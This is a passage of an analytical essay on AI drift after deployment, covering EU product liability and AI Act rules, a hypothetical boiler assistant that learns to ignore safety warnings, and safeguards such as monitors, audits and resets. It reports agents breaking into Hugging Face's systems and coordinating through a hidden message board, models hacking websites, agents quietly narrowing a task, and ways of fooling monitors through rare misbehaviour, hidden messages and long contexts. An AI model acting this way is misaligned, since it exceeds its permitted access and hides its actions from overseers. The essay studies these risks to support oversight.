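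*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) requires member states of the European Communities to make producers liable, through national law, for damage caused by defects in their products, even if the producers were not careless. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given all the circumstances, including when the producer put it into circulation. Article 7(b) gives producers a defence if they prove that the defect probably did not exist at that time or arose later. A bicycle maker could use this defence if a repair shop had fitted the brakes badly.

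A legal defect is a lack of expected safety, so a court need not treat all drift as initial misalignment, or consider only how the system behaved on release day. Under the first view, every harmful change would count as a defect present at release, and no developer could defend itself by arguing that the defect arose later. Under the second, most developers could. Any tyre will eventually fail with use, but one that bursts after 1,000 kilometres of ordinary driving was probably defective when sold, even though it held air in the shop, while one that bursts after 80,000 kilometres was probably sound. Similarly, a court could treat a model that goes wrong after two weeks of routine notes differently from one that changes only after a very strange history.

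A producer can also avoid liability under Article 7(e) if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was too limited to reveal the defect. A developer could therefore concede that a fault existed at release and still win if nobody could have found it then.

### How the new directive treats learning

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will replace the 1985 directive. It classifies software as a product. It also keeps the later-defect defence, in Article 11(1)(c), but limits it.

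Under Article 7(2)(c) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Recital 32, which guides interpretation but is not itself a rule, bases this on people's legitimate expectation that makers will design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. According to the recital, a maker that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

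This is the part of the directive closest to step 2, since an ability to learn is a second-order disposition that a product has at release. But a product that can learn is not automatically defective. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) describes two tests that legal scholars have proposed. One compares the product's risk with the risk if a person did the same task. The other is whether the maker could have avoided or reduced the unpredictable behaviour with a reasonable alternative.

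The directive can also make a maker liable without tracing the fault back to release. If the maker keeps control of a product after release, Article 7(2)(e) directs attention to the moment when that control ended. Under Article 11(2), the maker loses the later-defect defence if the defect is due to any of the following, provided it is within the maker's control:

- software, including updates
- a related service, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions
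- a lack of updates needed to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product

Recital 50 makes clear that this covers defects that machine-learning algorithms produce after release.

Under Article 4(5), "control" covers components and modifications that the maker supplies or consents to, and the ability to supply software updates. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the original proposal defined control by the maker's authorisation alone. The addition matters for AI because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually update it. Of two developers with identical models, only the one that could still update its model would lose the defence.

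Under Recital 40, however, if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified system should count as released when the modification happens, rather than at the original release. An injured person normally has ten years from release to bring a claim against the maker under Article 17, and a substantial modification restarts that period.

Izquierdo Grau considers the maker's control the crucial factor and doubts that a fixed ten-year limit suits products that keep changing. He also describes a European Law Institute proposal, which lawmakers did not adopt, that would have lifted the limit for damage caused by machine learning unless the maker could prove that the defect was already in the product at release. The later-defect defence requires the maker to prove the opposite.

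He is less convincing when he claims that continuous learning should mean generative AI. A frozen language model is generative but does not learn from use, and a fraud detector can retrain every night without generating anything.

### When the new liability rules apply

The new directive applies to products released after 8 December 2026. Its original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which meant neither directive covered products released on 9 December, since the old one covers only those released before that date. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction, which the Official Journal published on 7 May 2026.

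Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* describes them as "racing" to do so. The old rules will still cover products released before then, so courts will probably apply both sets for years. An assistant released in November 2026 might move to the new rules if a later update substantially modified it, because recital 39 treats such a product as new.

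### Planned and unplanned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Its rules on continued learning apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants. The purchasing assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

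Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count. For example, a recruitment tool's monthly adjustments to the weight it gives work experience are planned changes if they stay within limits that the provider tested and documented. If the tool starts rejecting people with career breaks because managers have often done so, the change is unplanned, and it is substantial if the tool no longer meets the requirements.

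The Act's distinction therefore depends on what the provider planned, not on what training made possible. A change could come entirely from trained dispositions and still be a substantial modification because nobody foresaw it. The exception for planned changes gives providers a reason to decide in advance how far a system may change, and a vague statement that the system "may adapt to its users" would hardly qualify.

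Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a high-risk system continues to learn, its provider must design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect future operations in this way. The provider must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. An assistant that reads its own notes has such a loop, but the Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the rule covers an assistant whose weights stay fixed while its notes grow.

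Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life after release, to check that it still meets the requirements. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it too, and to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a system changes slowly, six months may be too short to keep a record of how the change began.

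In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the main high-risk requirements but did not change the definition of a substantial modification, the exception for planned learning or the rule on feedback loops.

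| Subject | Date as amended |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template | 2 September 2027 |

High-risk systems released before the relevant date generally have a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends the grace period to further units of the same type and model. An assistant's notes could change its behaviour considerably without anyone changing its design, so such drift might not end the grace period.

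The amended Article 25(2) applies when another company takes over as provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system. The original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it the technical access it needs for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

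### A customer connects its own memory store

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer sells a landlord an assistant that operates the boiler in a block of flats. The landlord connects it to the company's own memory store. Over the next few months, the assistant records that tenants complain when the boiler shuts down, that restarting it stops the complaints, and that engineers found nothing wrong after three warnings. By July it restarts the boiler after every warning without calling an engineer. One warning is genuine, and a tenant suffers carbon monoxide poisoning.

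The tenant can claim under the new directive, which covers personal injury. The landlord could not use it to recover lost rent, because it compensates only individuals, not companies. It also excludes purely financial losses, so the company in the purchasing example would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

The tenant would argue that the assistant lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the developer could have foreseen customers giving it a memory. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10(4) of the directive makes this easier in complex cases. If proof is excessively difficult even after the developer has disclosed its evidence, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption. Under Recital 48, she does not have to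 explain the AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult.

The developer would reply that the assistant called an engineer after every warning when it was new, and that a fresh copy without the notes still does. It would argue that the defect arose later and came from the landlord's memory store. Recital 18 helps the developer, because under it a maker does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

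But the tenant could answer that the store only kept accurate notes, and that the assistant's own software turned three false alarms into a habit of ignoring warnings. If the developer could still update that software, she would argue, Article 11(2) rules out the later-defect defence. A court that agreed would not have to decide whether the fault existed in January, but it would still have to decide the causal question of whether the defect was due to the software.

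The developer might also argue that connecting the store was a substantial modification outside its control, which would make the landlord a manufacturer under Article 8(2). Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. The landlord would reply that it had used an ordinary feature and that any competent risk assessment would have considered long-term memory.

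Even if the landlord is not a manufacturer, the tenant may have a claim against it under national negligence law for leaving the notes unread for six months. The landlord's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owes her for a defective product, because Article 13(1) rules out reductions for the acts or omissions of third parties.

Several facts could change the outcome:

| Fact | If true | If false |
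|---|---|---|
| The developer could still update the assistant in July | It probably loses the later-defect defence for faults in its software | It has a better chance of using the defence |
| The developer presented long-term memory as part of the product | The store may count as a component within its control | Allowing the connection was probably not consent |
| The developer's risk assessment covered long-term memory | The landlord is unlikely to count as a manufacturer | The landlord may count as one if the connection also increased the risk |
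| A fresh copy without notes also ignores warnings | The fault was probably there at release | The developer can argue that the fault arose later |
| Safety required an update that the developer could have supplied but did not | The missing update is another reason to refuse the defence | The tenant has to rely on other grounds |

The parties could also test rival models on the same notes. If most of the models called an engineer, this would suggest that a safer design was possible. That alone would not prove a defect, because under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better one exists.

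If the tenant sues only the developer, she may have trouble obtaining the notes. The directive's disclosure rule covers evidence that the defendant holds, but the landlord owns the store, so she may have to use national procedural law to get the notes from the landlord.

The developer's remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect. Under Article 11(1)(e), the defect must now have been undiscoverable throughout the period of the developer's control, not just at release. The standard in Recital 52 is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer knew. Dabas and colleagues had already shown in 2026 that irrelevant memories can degrade an agent's choices, so this defence would be difficult to make in 2027. Member states can keep or introduce rules that exclude the defence, subject to conditions.

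The AI Act's high-risk rules would not yet apply to the assistant in July 2027. Later, it could be high-risk if it served as a safety component of a product covered by Annex I. Under the 2026 amendments, safety components include systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not those used only for convenience or automation unrelated to safety.

The tenant could win without anyone finding out why the assistant changed. If the developer failed to disclose relevant logs, the court would presume under Article 10(2)(a) that the product was defective, though the developer could rebut this. That would be fair to her, but nobody would learn what the weights and the notes each contributed. The developer could also win on grounds unrelated to the cause, for example because the defect had been there from the start and nobody could have discovered it. An engineer would still need the notes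 and a fresh copy of the model to find out why the assistant began ignoring warnings.

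## Whether separate safeguards against drift are redundant

Step 5 of the initial-misalignment argument, the redundancy claim, is that good initial alignment makes separate safeguards against drift unnecessary. This claim is about preventing harm, whereas liability rules apply after someone has suffered it.

One version of the claim is true by definition. If a system would behave well after every history it could meet, then no experience can make it behave badly, and a safeguard against drift could only raise false alarms. A formula from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which thezvi describes in words, makes the reasoning explicit:

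expected harm = P × H × U

The expected harm from some kind of misalignment is P × H × U, where P is the probability that it occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Better training lowers P, while monitoring and resets lower U. If P is zero, so is the expected harm, and a developer gains nothing by lowering U.

A more practical version of the argument doesn't need P to be zero. Developers have limited budgets, and a better-trained model is safer wherever it runs, including at companies that switch off monitoring and on computers the developer cannot reach, while a monitor protects only the deployments that use it. If another million dollars would prevent more harm in training than in monitoring, the developer should spend it on training. This is a good argument about how to spend the next million, but the answer may change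 once training has removed the faults that are easy to find.

### Designing systems that cannot drift

Some designs might let a system keep learning without changing its values. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers a system whose goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, perhaps as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes. But people seem to store their values as a mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought. If AI systems do the same, it is hard to be confident that new experiences would never shift their values.

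Chan suggests, as a question to her audience, that solving continual learning in the right way could avoid the problem. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web. Beliefs at the edge change readily with experience, while those near the centre, such as the rules of logic and fundamental values, are much harder to dislodge. She asks whether existing methods could give a neural network a core that stays fixed. One of the methods she names, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the quantity that further training tries to minimise:

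L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new material, θᵢ is one of the model's weights, and θᵢ* is its value before the new training. Fᵢ estimates how much the model's earlier abilities depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn, but the penalty is high for changing the weights that mattered most before.

This might help with online training, but it would do nothing for the purchasing assistant, whose weights never changed. Chan also treats the fixed core as an unsolved problem, along with the question of how flexible people want a model's values to be. If someone did build it, it would restrict how the system learns after release. That restriction would be a safeguard against drift, so the suggestion doesn't support step 5, which relies on initial alignment alone.

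Redwood Research gives another reason why developers might not need separate safeguards against drift if their general controls are good enough. AI control means limiting what a system can do on the assumption that it may be working against its developer. A system that is hostile everywhere from release is more dangerous than one in which hostility starts out rare and spreads, so measures that contain the first should also contain the second. But those measures have to run throughout deployment. Redwood warns that plans for producing an aligned model in training won't necessarily catch misalignment that arises later.

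### Alignment and the evidence for it

A system could behave well after every possible history without anyone being able to show it. Suppose a developer tests the purchasing assistant on 3,000 histories, drawn independently and at random from the kind it will meet in use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

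(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

If the failure rate were above 0.1%, the tests would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million similar histories. The upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, provided none of them fail, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million histories. At three months each, they would cover 750,000 years of purchasing. A simulation could run much faster than a real office, but it would also have to simulate the managers and suppliers.

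The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. Suppose the developer initially thinks it equally likely that its model never fails or that it fails after one history in 10,000. A model that fails at that rate would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time. A clean result should therefore raise the developer's confidence that the model never fails only from 50% to 57%.

Whether a safeguard is worth having then depends on the stakes. The developer has a 43% chance of having the flawed model, which would fail 100 times in a million deployments, so it should expect about 43 failures. A safeguard that stopped 80% of them would prevent about 34. At $10 per deployment, it would cost about $290,000 for each failure prevented. That is too much to pay to stop a few split orders, but it may be cheap if the assistant controls boilers in blocks of flats. The developer can therefore use Step 5 to make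 a sound decision about a low-stakes product even when nobody knows whether the model is aligned.

### Why the bound is too optimistic for long deployments

Real tests rarely meet the assumptions behind the 0.1% figure. The table shows how much the upper bound rises if one assumption is false and the 3,000 tests still produce no failures.

| Problem with the tests | 95% upper bound on failures |
|---|---|
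| None | 0.1% of histories |
| They represent only 99% of the histories that occur in use | 1.1% of histories |
| They are minor variations on 30 basic histories | Up to 9.5% of histories |
| Each covers one week, but a deployment lasts a year | 5.1% of deployments |

In the second row, the tests give no information about the remaining 1% of histories, and the system could fail in all of them. Anthropic acknowledges in its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview that an assessment generally cannot cover every situation a model will meet. It thinks the remaining risk of this kind comes from changes in how its staff use the model, such as heavy use of new software for running it as an agent. An Anthropic audit also missed a test model whose fault appeared only after repeated use of a memory file.

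The third row covers the worst case, in which all the variations on a basic history succeed or fail together, so the developer has in effect run only 30 tests. This is a realistic danger when one language model writes thousands of test histories from a few templates.

The last row assumes that the risk is the same every week, but it may grow in a system that accumulates notes. A 50-round test would have missed the collapse that Shao and colleagues saw at round 60. If Redwood is right that an audit cannot reproduce the long process by which real notes accumulate, longer tests with invented notes would only partly solve the problem.

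A system might also pass testing by misbehaving too rarely for testers to notice. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could take a harmless action at a chosen low rate, and the model did worse than earlier ones. In more realistic conditions, with no obvious source of randomness, every model's rate fell to zero. Current models therefore seem poor at this form of deception. The purchasing assistant didn't need to deceive testers this way, because it had no misbehavior to conceal on release day.

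Deployments can also fail together. In the essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson warns that many agents work in the same codebase or read the same websites. If something there brings out misalignment, it can affect all of them. An average of 1,000 failures in a million deployments could mean that failures occur steadily and a developer soon learns from them, or that there is a 0.1% chance of all million failing at once, with nothing visibly wrong beforehand.

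### What each safeguard can do

The table compares six safeguards. Here, an initial fault already guides the system's behavior at release, as a hidden goal would. A later fault comes from experience, like the purchasing assistant's preference for speed.

| Safeguard | If the fault was initial | If the fault arose later | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider training conditions | Can remove it before release | Make some harmful histories harmless, mainly those resembling the training | Producing long, realistic histories and training on them |
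| Repeated audits | Give testers another chance to find it | Can detect it once it has appeared | Staff and computing time, and the model may adapt to the tests |
| Readable memory | Helps if the fault affects what the system writes down | Shows when and how the change began | Someone has to read it, and less readable formats may work better |
| Memory limits | Do little unless the fault needs memory to cause harm | Slow its growth and spread | Loss of useful knowledge |
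| Resets to the starting state | Bring the fault back | Remove it, perhaps only for a time | Loss of everything the system has learned |
| Comparison with a copy without memory | Usually reveals nothing, because both copies have the fault | Can reveal it, because the copies disagree | An extra run for each decision, and false alarms |

Only wider training can remove either kind of fault before it does harm, which is the best reason for a developer to start there. Some of this training does not require long histories. Redwood expects that teaching a model to be honest and follow firm rules would also make it less likely to spread bad values through its memory. But developers cannot keep repeating the whole process as a system changes. Chan describes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's basic training as massive and expensive.

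She raises the same problem for audits. In one future she imagines, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. Together they would produce 720,000 new versions a day, far too many for the extensive testing that developers now do before a release. Redwood makes the more mundane point that the people who audit models may already be busy with the next model.

Chan suggests two kinds of check that take fewer resources. A probe is a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. She says probes classify outputs about as well as language models do, with a fraction of the resources. Metamorphic testing checks whether answers that ought to match still do, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. An engineer could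 check that the purchasing assistant applies the same signature rule whether or not a manager is on leave. If the company changed the rule, both answers should change together. Chan says that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and that they probably won't be enough.

Readable memory is useful only if someone reads it. The Claude agents that quietly narrowed their research task recorded the decision in plain text, but no one read it until three days later. Redwood suggests watching for statistical signs, such as a note that agents refer to unusually often, or for notes that change how agents behave. It also warns that text may be a less efficient form of memory, and that agents could hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

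Long records also make misconduct harder for automated monitors to find. Anthropic tested a monitor on 20 difficult cases, three times each, and it flagged 87%. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens (short fragments of text) of harmless material before the misconduct, the rate fell to 63%. When it added another 200,000 tokens after the misconduct, the rate fell to 32%. Anthropic notes that this last condition is less like its normal practice, because it runs the monitor many times during a long session. Someone who checked an agent's work only once every few months would not have the benefit of such frequent monitoring.

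A developer can also limit what any one agent remembers. Redwood's suggestions include using several memory stores, giving some agents no memory, and deleting memories regularly. With separate stores, each agent keeps most of its experience, but a bad note can reach fewer other agents. The purchasing company could give each team its own store, but then a useful discovery about a supplier would not reach the other teams either.

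The safeguard aimed most directly at drift compares the assistant's decisions with those of a copy that has no memory. This amounts to running the same-question test on live decisions. The two may reasonably disagree, though, because the copy doesn't know what the assistant has learned. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them harmful. If the copy objects to 80% of the harmful decisions and 5% of the others, it will raise 575 alarms, of which only 80 are correct. Redwood adds that the copy needs its own computation instead of sharing the assistant's.

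Finnveden and colleagues accept that a supervisor with less context may misjudge many actions, but they think it could still prevent catastrophic ones. The company might therefore let the copy block only large or irreversible purchases. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. Such a monitor may notice an initial fault that a copy of the assistant would share. But when it disagrees with the assistant, an engineer cannot tell whether the cause is the assistant's notes or the difference between the models, so neither check can replace the other.

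Redwood thinks that three measures, if developers carry them out well, could remove much of the risk while leaving the model nearly as useful: continuing audits, a monitor without long-term memory, and help from the AI system itself. Redwood did not test these measures, and it still called the danger speculative.

### The value of a sound starting state

In Redwood's scenario, the AI system is not broadly misaligned when deployment begins, so the developer can ask it for help. A fresh copy could write test memories containing harmful ideas to show the developer how readily those ideas spread. It could also inspect the real memory for signs of trouble. This works best early on, because a copy that reads a persuasive note may come to agree with it and decide not to report it.

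Fresh copies can also help with important decisions. Finnveden and colleagues propose starting several completely reset copies of a system, informing them in different ways and letting them discuss what to do. They have in mind an institution that wants to keep its values for a very long time, but the method would also work for decisions about the landlord's boiler. One copy could begin with the engineers' reports and another with the tenants' complaints. If both wanted to call an engineer while the experienced assistant wanted to restart the boiler, someone should investigate why the assistant disagreed with them.

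Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if drift is random, a majority vote among many systems with slightly different experience can cancel it out. If each of 11 assistants has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least six have drifted is about 0.03%. But if all 11 read the same notes and drift together, the chance of a bad majority is still 10%, so the vote is no safer than relying on one assistant.

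All these methods require a sound model to begin with. If the purchasing model had favoured speed over permission from its first day, a reset would restore that preference and fresh copies would recommend it. Better training therefore reduces how often later safeguards are needed and makes them more effective when they are used. Step 5 leaves this out because it treats good training as a replacement for safeguards.

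A reset may only postpone the failure, because it leaves the cause in place. Suppose the purchasing assistant always starts to split orders after 90 days of delays. Resetting it every 60 days prevents this, but if the company resets it every 120 days, it splits orders for the last 30 days of each cycle, a quarter of the time. And if the assistant has rewritten the order form to suggest smaller orders before a reset, the reset copy may start splitting orders within a week because of the form.

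Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through a hidden message board. According to Anderson, OpenAI had unknowingly cleared the original board, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. They seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck on their tasks, and clearing the board didn't stop them from getting stuck. Anderson adds that repeated clearing could favour the groups of agents that are most persistent and best at hiding.

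Even so, a delay gives engineers time to find the cause. They can retrain the model, change the order form or ask managers to appoint deputies when they go on leave. A reset after an irreversible act is less useful, because it can't restore the money or the tenant's health.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could more likely than not eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. They assume AI systems at least as capable as people, and an institution willing to invest in resets, supervision and votes. Some of their options have drawbacks. A cautious institution could keep its systems away from any input that made them disagree and, at the extreme, forbid any reasoning that might change their values. That would also preserve any mistakes in the original values.

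### How developers report on change after release

In its April 2026 update, Anthropic argues that misalignment would have trouble spreading widely among instances of Mythos Preview without someone noticing. It considers the spread of unusual text that brings out misalignment and of complex plans for several instances to carry out. An instance can reach others by changing code, sending internal messages or asking a user to post something. Staff or automated monitors watch these channels, and recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers that monitors cannot decode. Anthropic thinks somebody would probably come across such material if a large amount of it reached hundreds of instances over a few days. The first attempt might also fail to spread and still be noticed.

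This gives some protection against harm that takes days to prepare or that people can undo, but much less against a quick and irreversible act. Agents could also communicate on the open internet, where there is less monitoring, but Anthropic considered that risk low because Mythos Preview was not very widely deployed. The argument is also stronger for strange or complicated messages than for ordinary ones. A manager could read "small orders need no signature" in the purchasing assistant's notes and see nothing wrong.

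Redwood Research considers this analysis largely good but ad hoc, since Anthropic does not return to it when assessing the model's overall alignment and risk. Redwood proposes that Anthropic add the spread of misalignment between instances to its list of pathways to serious harm. The nearest existing entry covers a model that sets up copies of itself outside the company's control, but misalignment can spread without that. Redwood also proposes that Anthropic assess whether a model's motivations stay stable during deployment, instead of implicitly assuming that its initial motivations are representative, an assumption close to step 5.

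Redwood expects Anthropic to need new arguments once models become better at secret, long-term planning, and it doubts two obvious ones. The first is that models' goals did not spread in earlier deployments, so they probably won't in the next one. But greater capability is what would make spread possible, and the record of no spread may not last. The shared-notebook case at Anthropic is at least a mild counterexample. The second argument is that a model would not know when to start spreading its goals, so people would notice its failed attempts. Redwood replies that instances with no good opportunity might not try, which would concentrate the attempts where they could succeed.

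Redwood found less on the subject in other developers' documents. It found no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of a model in Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1, xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's system card for GPT 5.5. OpenAI reported much more relevant evidence than the other two, including evidence about monitoring, and Google DeepMind had acknowledged related concerns about goal drift elsewhere. Meta did notably better in its report on Muse Spark, which combined the evidence into an overall assessment but did not mention spread during deployment. Redwood's criticism covers only those documents, not the reports for later models.

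Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report listed eight pathways, up from six. According to thezvi, the two additions are interference with research at other AI developers and interference with decisions in major governments, so spread between instances still had no entry of its own.

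In the August report, Anthropic contrasts context-dependent misalignment with pervasive misalignment, which affects many inputs. thezvi doubts that calling misalignment context-dependent should reassure anyone, because the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it stands to gain a great deal.

Anthropic also formally reviewed Model 2, its most capable internal model, before its staff began using it, and at first allowed only limited use in better-controlled settings. thezvi welcomes this, but notes that the review was much shorter than a full assessment and that its evidence would come mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. Such a review can catch existing faults, but not those that months of use will produce.

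thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem as reliably as it expects. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. In April, Anthropic had said that its automated monitoring of internal use did not cover most evaluations, so the failure may reflect a gap in coverage more than a weakness in the monitors. Spreading misalignment could exploit the same kind of gap.

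Anderson finds the August report's assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, but thinks Anthropic underestimates the danger of very widespread failures that happen together. He expects many of the report's arguments to weaken as models improve and developers train more of them to work in groups. He cites a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate. This finding is some of the better evidence that safeguards against drift need not be elaborate, though Anderson cautions that it may partly reflect the difficulty of simulating the ideas that would actually spread.
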